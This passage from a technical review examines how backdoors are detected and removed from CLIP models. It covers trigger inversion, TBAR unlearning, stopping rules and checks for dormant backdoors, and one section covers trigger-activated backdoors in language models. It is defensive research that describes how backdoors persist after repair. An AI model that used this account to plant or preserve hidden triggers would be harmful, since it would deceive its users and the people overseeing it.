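| Blended | CIFAR-100, orange | 88.78%, 84.49% | 99.98%, 0.48% |
| Blended | SUN397, river | 74.81%, 62.91% | 99.85%, 5.08% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-100, orange | 88.78%, 87.43% | 99.80%, 0.53% |
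| WaNet | SUN397, river | 74.91%, 73.84% | 99.80%, 1.72% |

Surprisingly, on SUN397, a vector that strengthens the link between a trigger and "orange" also removes a link between the same trigger and "river". The text encoder was frozen throughout, so the vector must change how the image encoder responds to the trigger, regardless of the label.

The Blended result on SUN397 is less convincing than the others. The subtraction removed the backdoor, but it also removed nearly all the clean accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by almost 12 points to 62.91%, close to the 61.46% that the original CLIP scored before any fine-tuning.

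### Putting the recovered patch in the forget set

For the harder case, Abdelraheem and colleagues reused the CLIP models they had backdoored with image-caption pairs. This time they built the forget sets from DECREE's patches and the inferred labels. The rest of the procedure was the same, except for a stopping rule discussed in the next section.

The results were compared with those of three methods that need no trigger. These methods train the suspect model on 100,000 clean pairs, whereas the forget set for the planted trigger has only 1,500. The simplest continues CLIP's ordinary training. CleanCLIP also trains the model to match each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. RoCLIP periodically replaces images' captions with similar ones from a pool.

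Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy first and then the ASR of the planted trigger, for ViT-B/32.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.69%, 84.48% | 61.39%, 99.67% | 61.32%, 93.12% | 61.36%, 99.01% |
| Clean data: ordinary training | 51.41%, 13.72% | 51.77%, 2.01% | 51.58%, 0.05% | 51.46%, 10.26% |
| Clean data: RoCLIP | 50.02%, 47.91% | 51.84%, 6.40% | 48.26%, 0.04% | 52.61%, 4.34% |
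| Clean data: CleanCLIP | 51.41%, 4.11% | 51.02%, 0.05% | 51.09%, 0.04% | 51.12%, 5.51% |
| Planted trigger: gradient ascent | 59.89%, 7.95% | 59.92%, 0.01% | 58.71%, 0.04% | 58.25%, 0.10% |
| Planted trigger: TBAR | 59.28%, 0.38% | 60.46%, 0.09% | 60.14%, 0.05% | 59.02%, 0.42% |
| Recovered patch: gradient ascent | 60.41%, 8.30% | 56.92%, 76.40% | 60.22%, 35.67% | 56.52%, 3.01% |
| Recovered patch: TBAR | 60.29%, 0.33% | 55.56%, 0.90% | 56.85%, 0.64% | 55.41%, 5.43% |

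TBAR with a recovered patch reduced the ASR to less than 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. For BadNets, the recovered patch worked as well as the planted trigger and lowered accuracy slightly less. For the other two, the recovered patch lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points (Blended) and 4.5 points (WaNet), compared with about one point when TBAR used the planted trigger.

Gradient ascent depended much more on having the right trigger. For Blended, unlearning with the planted trigger left an ASR of 0.01%, while unlearning with the recovered patch left 76.40%. Abdelraheem and colleagues say that gradient ascent with DECREE's patches often removes much of the clean accuracy along with the backdoor. In the final results for Blended and WaNet, however, the planted trigger still works. Both problems could occur in the same run if accuracy falls so steeply that the defender has to stop before the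 backdoor is gone.

The clean-data methods removed some backdoors very well, but they lowered clean accuracy to around 51%. They also reduced performance on tasks outside the test. In the BadNets model, CleanCLIP reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.84% to 48.38%, while TBAR left it at 63.89%. But CleanCLIP used a learning rate ten times higher than TBAR's fine-tuning, and TBAR also used labelled ImageNet images to choose $\alpha$. Gentler training on clean data might have narrowed the gap.

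### The larger model

In ViT-L/14, clean accuracy hardly suffered, but the ASR results were more uneven:

| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP (dual-embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.89%, 99.93% | 74.76%, 99.94% | 74.76%, 99.80% | 74.83%, 99.97% |
| Clean data: ordinary training | 69.65%, 58.04% | 69.26%, 14.28% | 70.73%, 37.74% | 71.16%, 93.31% |
| Clean data: RoCLIP | 72.14%, 97.56% | 71.17%, 76.69% | 73.89%, 88.80% | 73.60%, 99.28% |
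| Clean data: CleanCLIP | 68.99%, 1.38% | 69.29%, 0.27% | 70.63%, 0.07% | 70.56%, 73.63% |
| Planted trigger: gradient ascent | 74.08%, 0.00% | 73.42%, 0.00% | 73.17%, 0.02% | 73.20%, 0.02% |
| Planted trigger: TBAR | 74.16%, 0.14% | 74.25%, 0.19% | 74.08%, 0.19% | 72.67%, 0.14% |
| Recovered patch: gradient ascent | 74.38%, 49.32% | 74.75%, 99.93% | 74.12%, 0.00% | – |
| Recovered patch: TBAR | 74.26%, 15.28% | 73.68%, 1.20% | 74.42%, 0.00% | – |

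On BadNets, TBAR with a recovered patch left an ASR of 15.28%, compared with 1.38% for CleanCLIP, although CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by over five points more. This result contradicts Abdelraheem and colleagues' claim that recovered patches match the clean-data methods at removing backdoors in this model.

The BadNets patch was also the smallest that DECREE recovered in these experiments, so it gave the clearest sign of a backdoor, but it was the least useful for removing one. The WaNet patch was more than twice as large and couldn't reproduce the planted warp, yet both methods reduced the ASR to zero with it. A patch's detection score evidently doesn't predict how well it will work in a forget set.

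The last column has no results for recovered patches because DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP (dual-embedding) and so provided no suitable patch. The backdoor is not hard to unlearn with the planted trigger. TBAR used it to reduce the ASR from 99.97% to 0.14%, whereas CleanCLIP left the ASR at 73.63%. InverTune also succeeded against this attack, using a patch it found by searching for a particular caption. Both successes suggest that the obstacle is DECREE's search.

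### Removing SIG with the "television" patch

The SIG model is the hardest case to explain. Its recovered patch made the model predict "television" instead of "banana", yet TBAR with this patch reduced the planted wave's ASR from 99.01% to 5.43%. The forget set presumably used captions about bananas, the target identified by comparing logits, though Abdelraheem and colleagues don't say so.

The repair was much worse than with the planted wave, which gave an ASR of 0.42% and a clean accuracy of 59.02%, compared with 55.41% for the recovered patch. With the recovered patch, gradient ascent also did better than TBAR on both measures, with an ASR of 3.01% and a clean accuracy of 56.52%. Perhaps this is because TBAR first has to train the model to connect the patch with "banana", a connection it doesn't yet make. Part of the task vector would then encode this new connection, and subtracting that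 part wouldn't help remove the backdoor. Gradient ascent skips this stage. But the paper gives only one result for each method, so the difference may be due to chance.

A simplified model shows how a patch that doesn't activate the backdoor could still help remove it. Let $a(x)$ be a list of features that the network detects in image $x$, and let the logit for "banana" be $w\cdot a(x)$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature. Fine-tuning on patched images captioned "banana" adds roughly $c\,a(p)$ to $w$, where $a(p)$ holds the typical features of a patched image and $c$ depends on the length of training. When TBAR subtracts this change $\alpha$ times, the "banana" logit of any image $x$ changes by

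$$-\alpha c\;a(p)\cdot a(x)$$

The logit falls most for images that share features with the patched ones, whether or not the patch was strong enough to make "banana" the top label.

Suppose there are three features: one created by the attack, one present in every photograph and one that responds to small patches. An ordinary photograph has the values (0, 1, 0), and a photograph with the wave has (1, 1, 0). Adding the recovered patch to an ordinary photograph activates the attack's feature only weakly, giving (0.4, 1, 1), and adding a random patch doesn't activate it at all, giving (0, 1, 1). The table shows what it takes to lower the "banana" logit of wave images by 12 points in this invented example.

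| Pattern in the forget set | Overlap with wave images | Overlap with ordinary images | Required $\alpha c$ | Fall in "banana" logit on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planted wave | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| recovered patch | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| random patch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

An edit based on any of the three patterns removes the backdoor if it is large enough, but a worse match requires a larger edit, which has more side effects. Training CLIP changes every layer, so in practice the side effects would extend beyond the "banana" logit.

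The SIG result in the example has three possible explanations. The patch may weakly activate the features that the attack created. The correct label may account for most of the result, almost regardless of the patch. Or the edit may be large enough to suppress the backdoor along with much else.

### Shared features below the threshold

The shift in the SIG model's "banana" logit is consistent with shared features, but the published comparison doesn't show that the patch caused the shift.

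Research on ordinary classifiers provides some indirect support. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) generated adversarial examples for an infected classifier without targeting a particular label. The classifier's internal features for these examples resembled those for images with the planted trigger, and the paper concludes that both activate the same neurons. If that holds for CLIP, a search run without knowledge of the trigger can find part of the mechanism behind it. But the examples were meant to change the classifier's output, so they don't show what happens when a pattern activates the same neurons too weakly to change it.

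Unlearning one trigger can also make a model unlearn another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, wrote something positive or negative, produced one of two fixed sentences, or changed to capitals or lower case. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation.

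In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of the text. The same training without any triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. But the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt to remove a different backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues then examined why some removals spread. For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured the average change $d_\ell$ in its activations on texts containing the French trigger, once after removing the French backdoor itself and once after removing another backdoor $b$. The distance between the two removals is

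$$\sum_\ell\big|\,d_\ell^{\,b}-d_\ell^{\,\text{French}}\,\big|$$

The French backdoor stayed almost fully active until this distance dropped below a threshold, then its ASR fell sharply. Across all the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was 0.929. So a removal spreads when it changes the network in much the same places, and by similar amounts, as the right removal would. But the distance ignores the direction of each change, so a small distance doesn't prove that two removals do the same thing.

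This may not apply to SIG. All eight triggers in the language models had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. In the SIG experiment, the small patch and the wave across the whole picture look nothing alike and share only the label. A similar measurement on CLIP would help, comparing how wave images' activations change when TBAR uses the recovered patch and when it uses the real wave.

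### How much the label does alone

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind InverTune, write in *Isolate Trigger* that if the defender knows the attacker's target label, unlearning reduces the ASR to below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers. They credit this claim to the BAERASER paper and don't test it themselves.

They still argue that defenders should recover the trigger precisely, partly because attackers increasingly hide triggers among the natural features of a class, and an imprecise search may return those features instead. They also compare six backdoors recovered and repaired with their own method. The pixel difference is the average difference between the planted and recovered triggers.

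| Classifier and trigger | Pixel difference | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| digits, two triggers | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| digits, square | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| traffic signs, square | 0.022 | 0.13% |
| faces, coloured square | 0.071 | 0.22% |
| digits, sine wave | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| traffic signs, sine wave | 0.290 | 2.60% |

The two columns rank the backdoors in the same order. But the two worst repairs are both of sine-wave backdoors, which may be harder to remove however precisely the defender recovers them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues would have had to repair the same model several times, with better and worse copies of its trigger, to isolate the effect of precision. Even their least precise copy left an ASR of only 2.60%, so in these small classifiers precision affected the last two or three percentage points of the drop in ASR, while the claim about random images concerns the first seventy.

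Other results suggest that a correct label is neither sufficient nor always necessary. InverTune's repair was much less effective when ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the correct label replaced the recovered patch. In the transfer experiment with SUN397, unlearning with the right trigger and the wrong label still reduced the ASR to between 1% and 5%. The label may matter more for SIG, because the text encoder wasn't frozen in that experiment, so the unlearning could also have shifted the embeddings of the captions about bananas.

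The training loss is another reason to doubt the label's role. Every caption in the recovered-patch forget set is about the same target. CLIP's contrastive loss only compares images and captions within a batch, so it doesn't change if every image in the batch becomes more similar to every caption by the same amount. It would therefore not directly train the model to link the patch to "banana". It might instead train the model to make the patched images equally similar to each caption, which is closer to strengthening the dense area. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't specify the loss for this step, so it isn't clear whether this applies to their results.

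The label can also produce a good score simply by making the model never answer "banana", which brings the ASR to zero. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs of each class, so such a model would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy. Accuracy on real bananas would reveal this, but Abdelraheem and colleagues report only the average over all classes.

### How much a large edit does alone

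The repair with the "television" patch lowered clean accuracy by 5.95 points, compared with 2.34 for the planted wave. Abdelraheem and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to fall to 90% of its earlier value, which is 55.22% for the SIG model. TBAR ended at 55.41%, just above that limit, and the Blended repair ended just as close to its own limit.

SIG also seems fairly fragile. Ordinary training on clean pairs, with no patch and no target label, reduced its ASR to 10.26%, and RoCLIP reduced it to 4.34%. TBAR's reduction to 5.43% is therefore weak evidence that the forget set contained anything specific to the backdoor. But the other two methods left clean accuracy at 51% to 53%, so TBAR achieved a similar reduction with less damage to clean accuracy.

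Losing accuracy doesn't guarantee that a backdoor disappears, either. Gradient ascent with the recovered patch lowered the Blended model's clean accuracy by 4.5 points but still left an ASR of 76.40%, so the direction of an edit matters as well as its size.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, tested something close to unlearning with an arbitrary patch. They studied model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several fine-tuned models. One of the ten CLIP models they merged had a backdoor from BadMerging, an attack that optimises its trigger to survive the merge. They trained their own backdoor with a plain white square, calculated its vector and subtracted a multiple of it from the merged model. The defence requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or target.

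On a task with 100 ImageNet classes, subtracting 0.3 times the vector reduced the attacker's ASR from 84.01% to 66.83%. Subtracting 0.5 times the vector reduced it to 50.74% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. An unrelated patch can therefore weaken a backdoor, but in this case the ASR stayed above half its original value. When Abdelraheem and colleagues applied TBAR with the planted trigger to merged models containing a BadMerging backdoor, the ASR fell to 0.14% or less. The two experiments merged different models, so comparing them shows only roughly how much the right trigger helps. Pawlak and colleagues also lost much less accuracy than the SIG repair did, and subtracting a larger multiple might have weakened the backdoor further.

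They also tested the reverse, adding one backdoor's vector to strengthen another. This worked well when the two patches were in different positions, but less well when the backdoors had different targets. Backdoors with the same target seem to share more structure in the weights, which would help any forget set with the right label.

### The missing controls

For SIG, the evidence best fits a mixture of causes. A large edit alone can weaken this backdoor, but TBAR achieved about the same ASR as CleanCLIP with 4.3 points more clean accuracy, so the patch, the label or both probably contributed. To separate the effects of the patch and the label, the repair would need to be repeated with a random patch and the label "banana", and again with the recovered patch and a wrong label. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report either experiment.

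| Forget set | If shared features matter most | If the label matters most | If the size of the edit matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| random patch, "banana" | much weaker removal | similar removal | similar removal |
| recovered patch, wrong label | perhaps partial removal | little removal | similar removal |

These comparisons would be fair only between repaired models with the same clean accuracy. Otherwise, a random patch could appear to work just because the defender subtracted more of its vector.

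InverTune's test with wrong labels doesn't fill this gap, because changing the label also made the method search for a different pattern. For the SIG model, using "television" as the label would show what happens when a defender trusts the first probe. But it would be a poor general control, because the model already gives patched images that label, so fine-tuning would have little to change. An unrelated label such as "bee" would better test whether the patch itself captures any part of the backdoor.

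## Checking that the backdoor is gone

After unlearning, a defender can stamp the recovered patch on photographs again and check whether the model still gives the target label. If it never does, that is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. The unlearning trained the model to ignore exactly this pattern, so the model would probably pass this test even if the planted trigger still worked.

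The *proxy ASR* is the share of images on which the recovered patch produces the target label. The *true ASR* is the same share for the planted trigger, and only someone who has the trigger can measure it. The defender has to rely on proxy ASR, clean accuracy and the size (PL1) of any patch that a new search finds. Abdelraheem and colleagues report true ASR after unlearning but not proxy ASR, so their results don't show how closely the two agree.

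Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a repair has removed the backdoor, as an experiment in the 2025 preprint of InverTune shows. Sun and colleagues repaired each model twice, once with the recovered patch and once with the universal perturbation they used to find the target label. For the Blended attack, repair with the perturbation left clean accuracy at 53.46% and true ASR at 89.92%, while repair with the patch left them at 53.50% and 0.14%.

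Across all six attacks, the true ASR averaged 53.21% after the repair with the perturbation. The preprint doesn't report whether the perturbation still worked afterwards, so these aren't confirmed cases of a low proxy ASR with a high true ASR.

### TBAR's stopping rule

With TBAR, the defender has to decide how large a multiple $\alpha$ of the task vector to subtract. Stopping as soon as the proxy ASR reaches zero seems natural, but Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the true ASR went on falling after that point. Their rule is therefore:

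1. Increase $\alpha$ in steps, checking the proxy ASR and clean accuracy each time.
2. Once the proxy ASR reaches zero, continue for a fixed number of further steps, typically ten.
3. Stop earlier if clean accuracy would fall below a floor. The floor is 90% of the accuracy before unlearning for ViT-B/32 and 98% for the larger ViT-L/14.

The floor on clean accuracy is necessary because a ruined model also has a low attack success rate (ASR). When Sun and colleagues removed the part of InverTune's loss that preserves normal behaviour, the ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

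The extra steps are based on an observation that required the planted triggers, so no defender could make it. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the rule on the same kinds of attack, and they don't say whether they chose ten steps before seeing the results. They also don't give the step size, so another defender's ten steps might change the model much more or much less.

### Zero for the patch, 75% for the trigger

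An invented example shows how the rule can fail. The *margin* is the "banana" logit minus the highest other logit, so the model answers "banana" whenever the margin is positive. Photographs with the recovered patch have margins between 0 and 2.5, and each step lowers them by 0.5. Photographs with the planted trigger have margins spread evenly between 4 and 12.

In model A, the patch and the trigger activate many of the same features, so each step also lowers the margins of triggered photographs by 0.9. In model B, they share fewer features, and each step lowers those margins by only 0.4. All the figures in the table are invented.

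| Step | Proxy ASR, both models | Clean accuracy, both models | True ASR, model A | True ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 58.5% | 38% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 57.0% | 0% | 75% |
| 20 | 0% | 55.5% | 0% | 50% |

The proxy ASR reaches zero at step 5, so the rule ends the search at step 15. By then the backdoor in model A is gone, but the one in model B still works on three quarters of images. The defender sees the same figures for both models. Continuing to step 20, where accuracy is just above the floor of 55.35%, would still leave model B with a true ASR of 50%.

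More generally, let $m$ be the largest margin of a patched photograph and $M$ the largest margin of a triggered one, and let each step lower them by $q$ and $r$. The proxy ASR reaches zero after $m/q$ steps and the true ASR after $M/r$, so ten extra steps are enough only if

$$\frac{M}{r}\le\frac{m}{q}+10$$

The right-hand side is 15 for both models, while the left-hand side is about 13 for model A and 30 for model B. A defender can measure $m$ and $q$ but not $M$ or $r$.

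### Where the search ended on CLIP

The published accuracies give some idea of which part of the rule ended each search. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each model kept after TBAR with a recovered patch.

| Model and attack | Clean accuracy kept | Floor | True ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 97.7% | 90% | 0.33% |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 90.5% | 90% | 0.90% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 92.7% | 90% | 0.64% |
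| ViT-B/32, SIG | 90.3% | 90% | 5.43% |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 99.2% | 98% | 15.28% |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 98.6% | 98% | 1.20% |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 99.5% | 98% | 0.00% |

The BadNets model on ViT-L/14 is the most informative. Its accuracy was still 0.87 percentage points above the floor, so the search probably ended because the ten extra steps had run out. If so, the proxy ASR had been zero for ten steps while the planted trigger still worked on 15.28% of images. The search could also have ended because the next step would have taken accuracy below the floor, but that would require rather large steps.

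A defender could drop the ten-step limit and always continue to the floor. This would reduce accuracy somewhat in models where the backdoor was already gone, but the result would no longer depend on how quickly the true ASR follows the proxy. The change wouldn't have helped much with SIG, which was already close to its floor.

### When the patch expresses an inherited bias

The rule is least reliable when the patch leads to a label that the original model also gives, as with the "television" patch from the SIG model. If the defender counts "banana" answers, the proxy ASR is zero before unlearning begins. The ten extra steps then start immediately, so the proxy ASR can't help the defender decide when to stop.

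If the defender counts "television" answers instead, the proxy ASR starts high and falls as the model unlearns a bias from pretraining. A proxy ASR of zero would then mean that the repair had removed this bias, which may have little to do with the planted wave. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't explain how they applied the rule to this model.

A better check would be to compare the "banana" logit on patched images with the same logit in a clean reference model. A similar comparison was used to identify the target before unlearning, but no repeat afterwards is reported. If the logit were still well above the reference value, the repair would be incomplete even with a proxy ASR of zero. A match would be weaker evidence that the repair had worked, because the patch might activate only part of the backdoor. As before unlearning, the defender should also make the comparison on photographs without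 the patch.

### Counting more than the target label

A low ASR shows only that the trigger no longer makes the model give the attacker's label. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, studied text classifiers and found that gradient ascent can move the trigger's effect to other classes instead of removing it. The ASR for the attacker's label then falls, but the trigger still causes errors. They prevent excessive unlearning with a penalty that adjusts during training.

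CLIP models might behave the same way, since gradient ascent only pushes triggered images away from captions about the target. Abdelraheem and colleagues count only "banana" answers, so a shift wouldn't show up in their ASR figures. A defender can easily check for one by adding the recovered patch to photographs and testing whether they get their correct labels again. For a patch from DECREE, it's also worth checking whether the embeddings of patched photographs still cluster together. Neither check shows how the model responds to the planted trigger.

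A stricter test counts every image for which the target is among the model's ten most likely labels. Sun and colleagues ran it with the planted trigger and found that, after InverTune's repair, "mushroom" was in the top ten for 3.42% of images in the Blended model and 2.60% in the BadCLIP (dual-embedding) model. Chance would give about 1% with a thousand labels, so little of either backdoor remained. After the repair with the universal perturbation, the figures were 98.01% and 81.88%. A defender could run the same test with the recovered patch.

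Researchers have already checked how repairs affect accuracy on other tasks. In the models with BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors, TBAR lowered accuracy on SUN397 by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points and changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than one point in either direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't specify whether these repairs used the planted trigger or the recovered patch. Either way, this check measures the harm done by the repair and gives no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

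The defender also needs to check the part of the model that people will use. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP by adjusting the text prompts for each class, leaving the weights of both encoders unchanged. This reduced the ASR of BadCLIP (dual-embedding) from 98.81% to 0.54%. But because the image encoder is unchanged, DECREE would return the same result as before the defence, and a chatbot that uses only this encoder would inherit the whole backdoor.

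### Searching the repaired model again

A defender can run trigger inversion again on the repaired model and compare the new patch with one from a clean reference model. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report doing this, so for TBAR it is still only a proposal, though a reasonable one. If the search finds another small patch that works in the repaired model but not in the reference model, the defender has good reason to continue the repair.

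Finding no such patch is much weaker evidence. The search settings alone can make a working backdoor seem to disappear, as Sun and colleagues' tests on unrepaired models show. With their usual penalty on mask size, the patch recovered from the SIG model had an ASR of 76.38%. With a penalty ten times as large, the recovered patch had an ASR of 0.05%, although the planted wave still worked on 82.57% of images. A defender should therefore use the same settings before and after the repair, and confirm that the first search found a working patch.

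Repeating the search from several random patches makes the check less dependent on any one search, which might settle on a poor solution. If each search had a 20% chance of finding what remained of the backdoor, ten independent searches would all miss it about 11% of the time. But if a natural pattern is easier to reach than the backdoor from nearly every starting patch, more searches will mostly find that pattern again. A penalty on patches that also work in the reference model, like the one AMDET uses for text encoders, might help.

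A different kind of search would be an even better check. After repairing a model with DECREE's patch, a defender could run InverTune's search for a universal perturbation and see whether the model keeps ranking one label first. This search might also reveal backdoors that DECREE misses from the start, such as BadCLIP (dual-embedding).

The defender could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the clean reference model, apply the whole repair and measure the true ASR. This would show how far the proxy can be trusted for that attack, but perhaps not for others, since BadNets and WaNet gave such different results on ViT-L/14.

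### Defences that looked better in earlier tests

Even a true ASR measured by researchers may not carry over to another model. The table shows how much the ASR of the planted trigger after CleanCLIP, a clean-data defence, varied across three papers from 2025.

| Attack | Sun and colleagues (ResNet-50) | Kong and colleagues (ResNet-50) | Abdelraheem and colleagues (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.62% | 19.40% | 4.11% |
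| Blended | 52.36% | 8.11% | 0.05% |
| SIG | 36.72% | 18.35% | 5.51% |
| WaNet | 24.98% | 26.47% | 0.04% |

Architecture can't explain all of this, because the first two columns use the same architecture. Harsher training doesn't explain the Blended results either, because Kong and colleagues' model had the lower ASR but kept a higher clean accuracy, 57.78% compared with 51.38% for Sun and colleagues' model.

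Results for PAR, another defence that trains on clean data, varied even more in Sun and colleagues' tests. Against BadCLIP (dual-embedding), it left an ASR of 1.17% on a ResNet-101 and 76.37% on a ViT-B/32.

### Dormant backdoors

Two papers from 2024 suggest that a backdoor may survive a repair even when the true ASR is close to zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that planted triggers still caused much of the same internal activity in repaired classifiers, although the final label was usually correct. They called these backdoors dormant and showed that an attacker could often reactivate them. In CLIP models repaired with CleanCLIP, reactivation raised the average ASR from 26.84% to 80.46%.

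The CLIP backdoors were not fully dormant to begin with, since the original triggers still worked on more than a quarter of images. Some of the increase may also have causes other than a surviving backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues tried the same attack on ordinary classifiers, it succeeded on 79.31% of images in repaired models and 61.72% in models that had never had a backdoor. Their measure of how much of a backdoor remains in a model requires images with the planted trigger, so a defender can't calculate it.

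Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. In their experiments on image classifiers, repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor when exposed to it again, while clean models did not. One of the defences that failed this test was FST, which four of the five researchers had earlier proposed. Models repaired with recovered triggers also relearned the backdoor, but models repaired with the planted trigger did not, and their average ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 2%.

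Min and colleagues conclude that recovered triggers miss some of the backdoor's features, and that most repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. Their method still uses recovered triggers but moves the weights further from the backdoored model's, as long as clean accuracy stays acceptable. After the same test, the average attack success rate was 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

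This supports TBAR's practice of continuing after the proxy ASR reaches zero, but it doesn't show that ten steps are enough for CLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't test whether their repaired models would relearn the backdoor, and neither do Sun and colleagues in the main text of their preprint.
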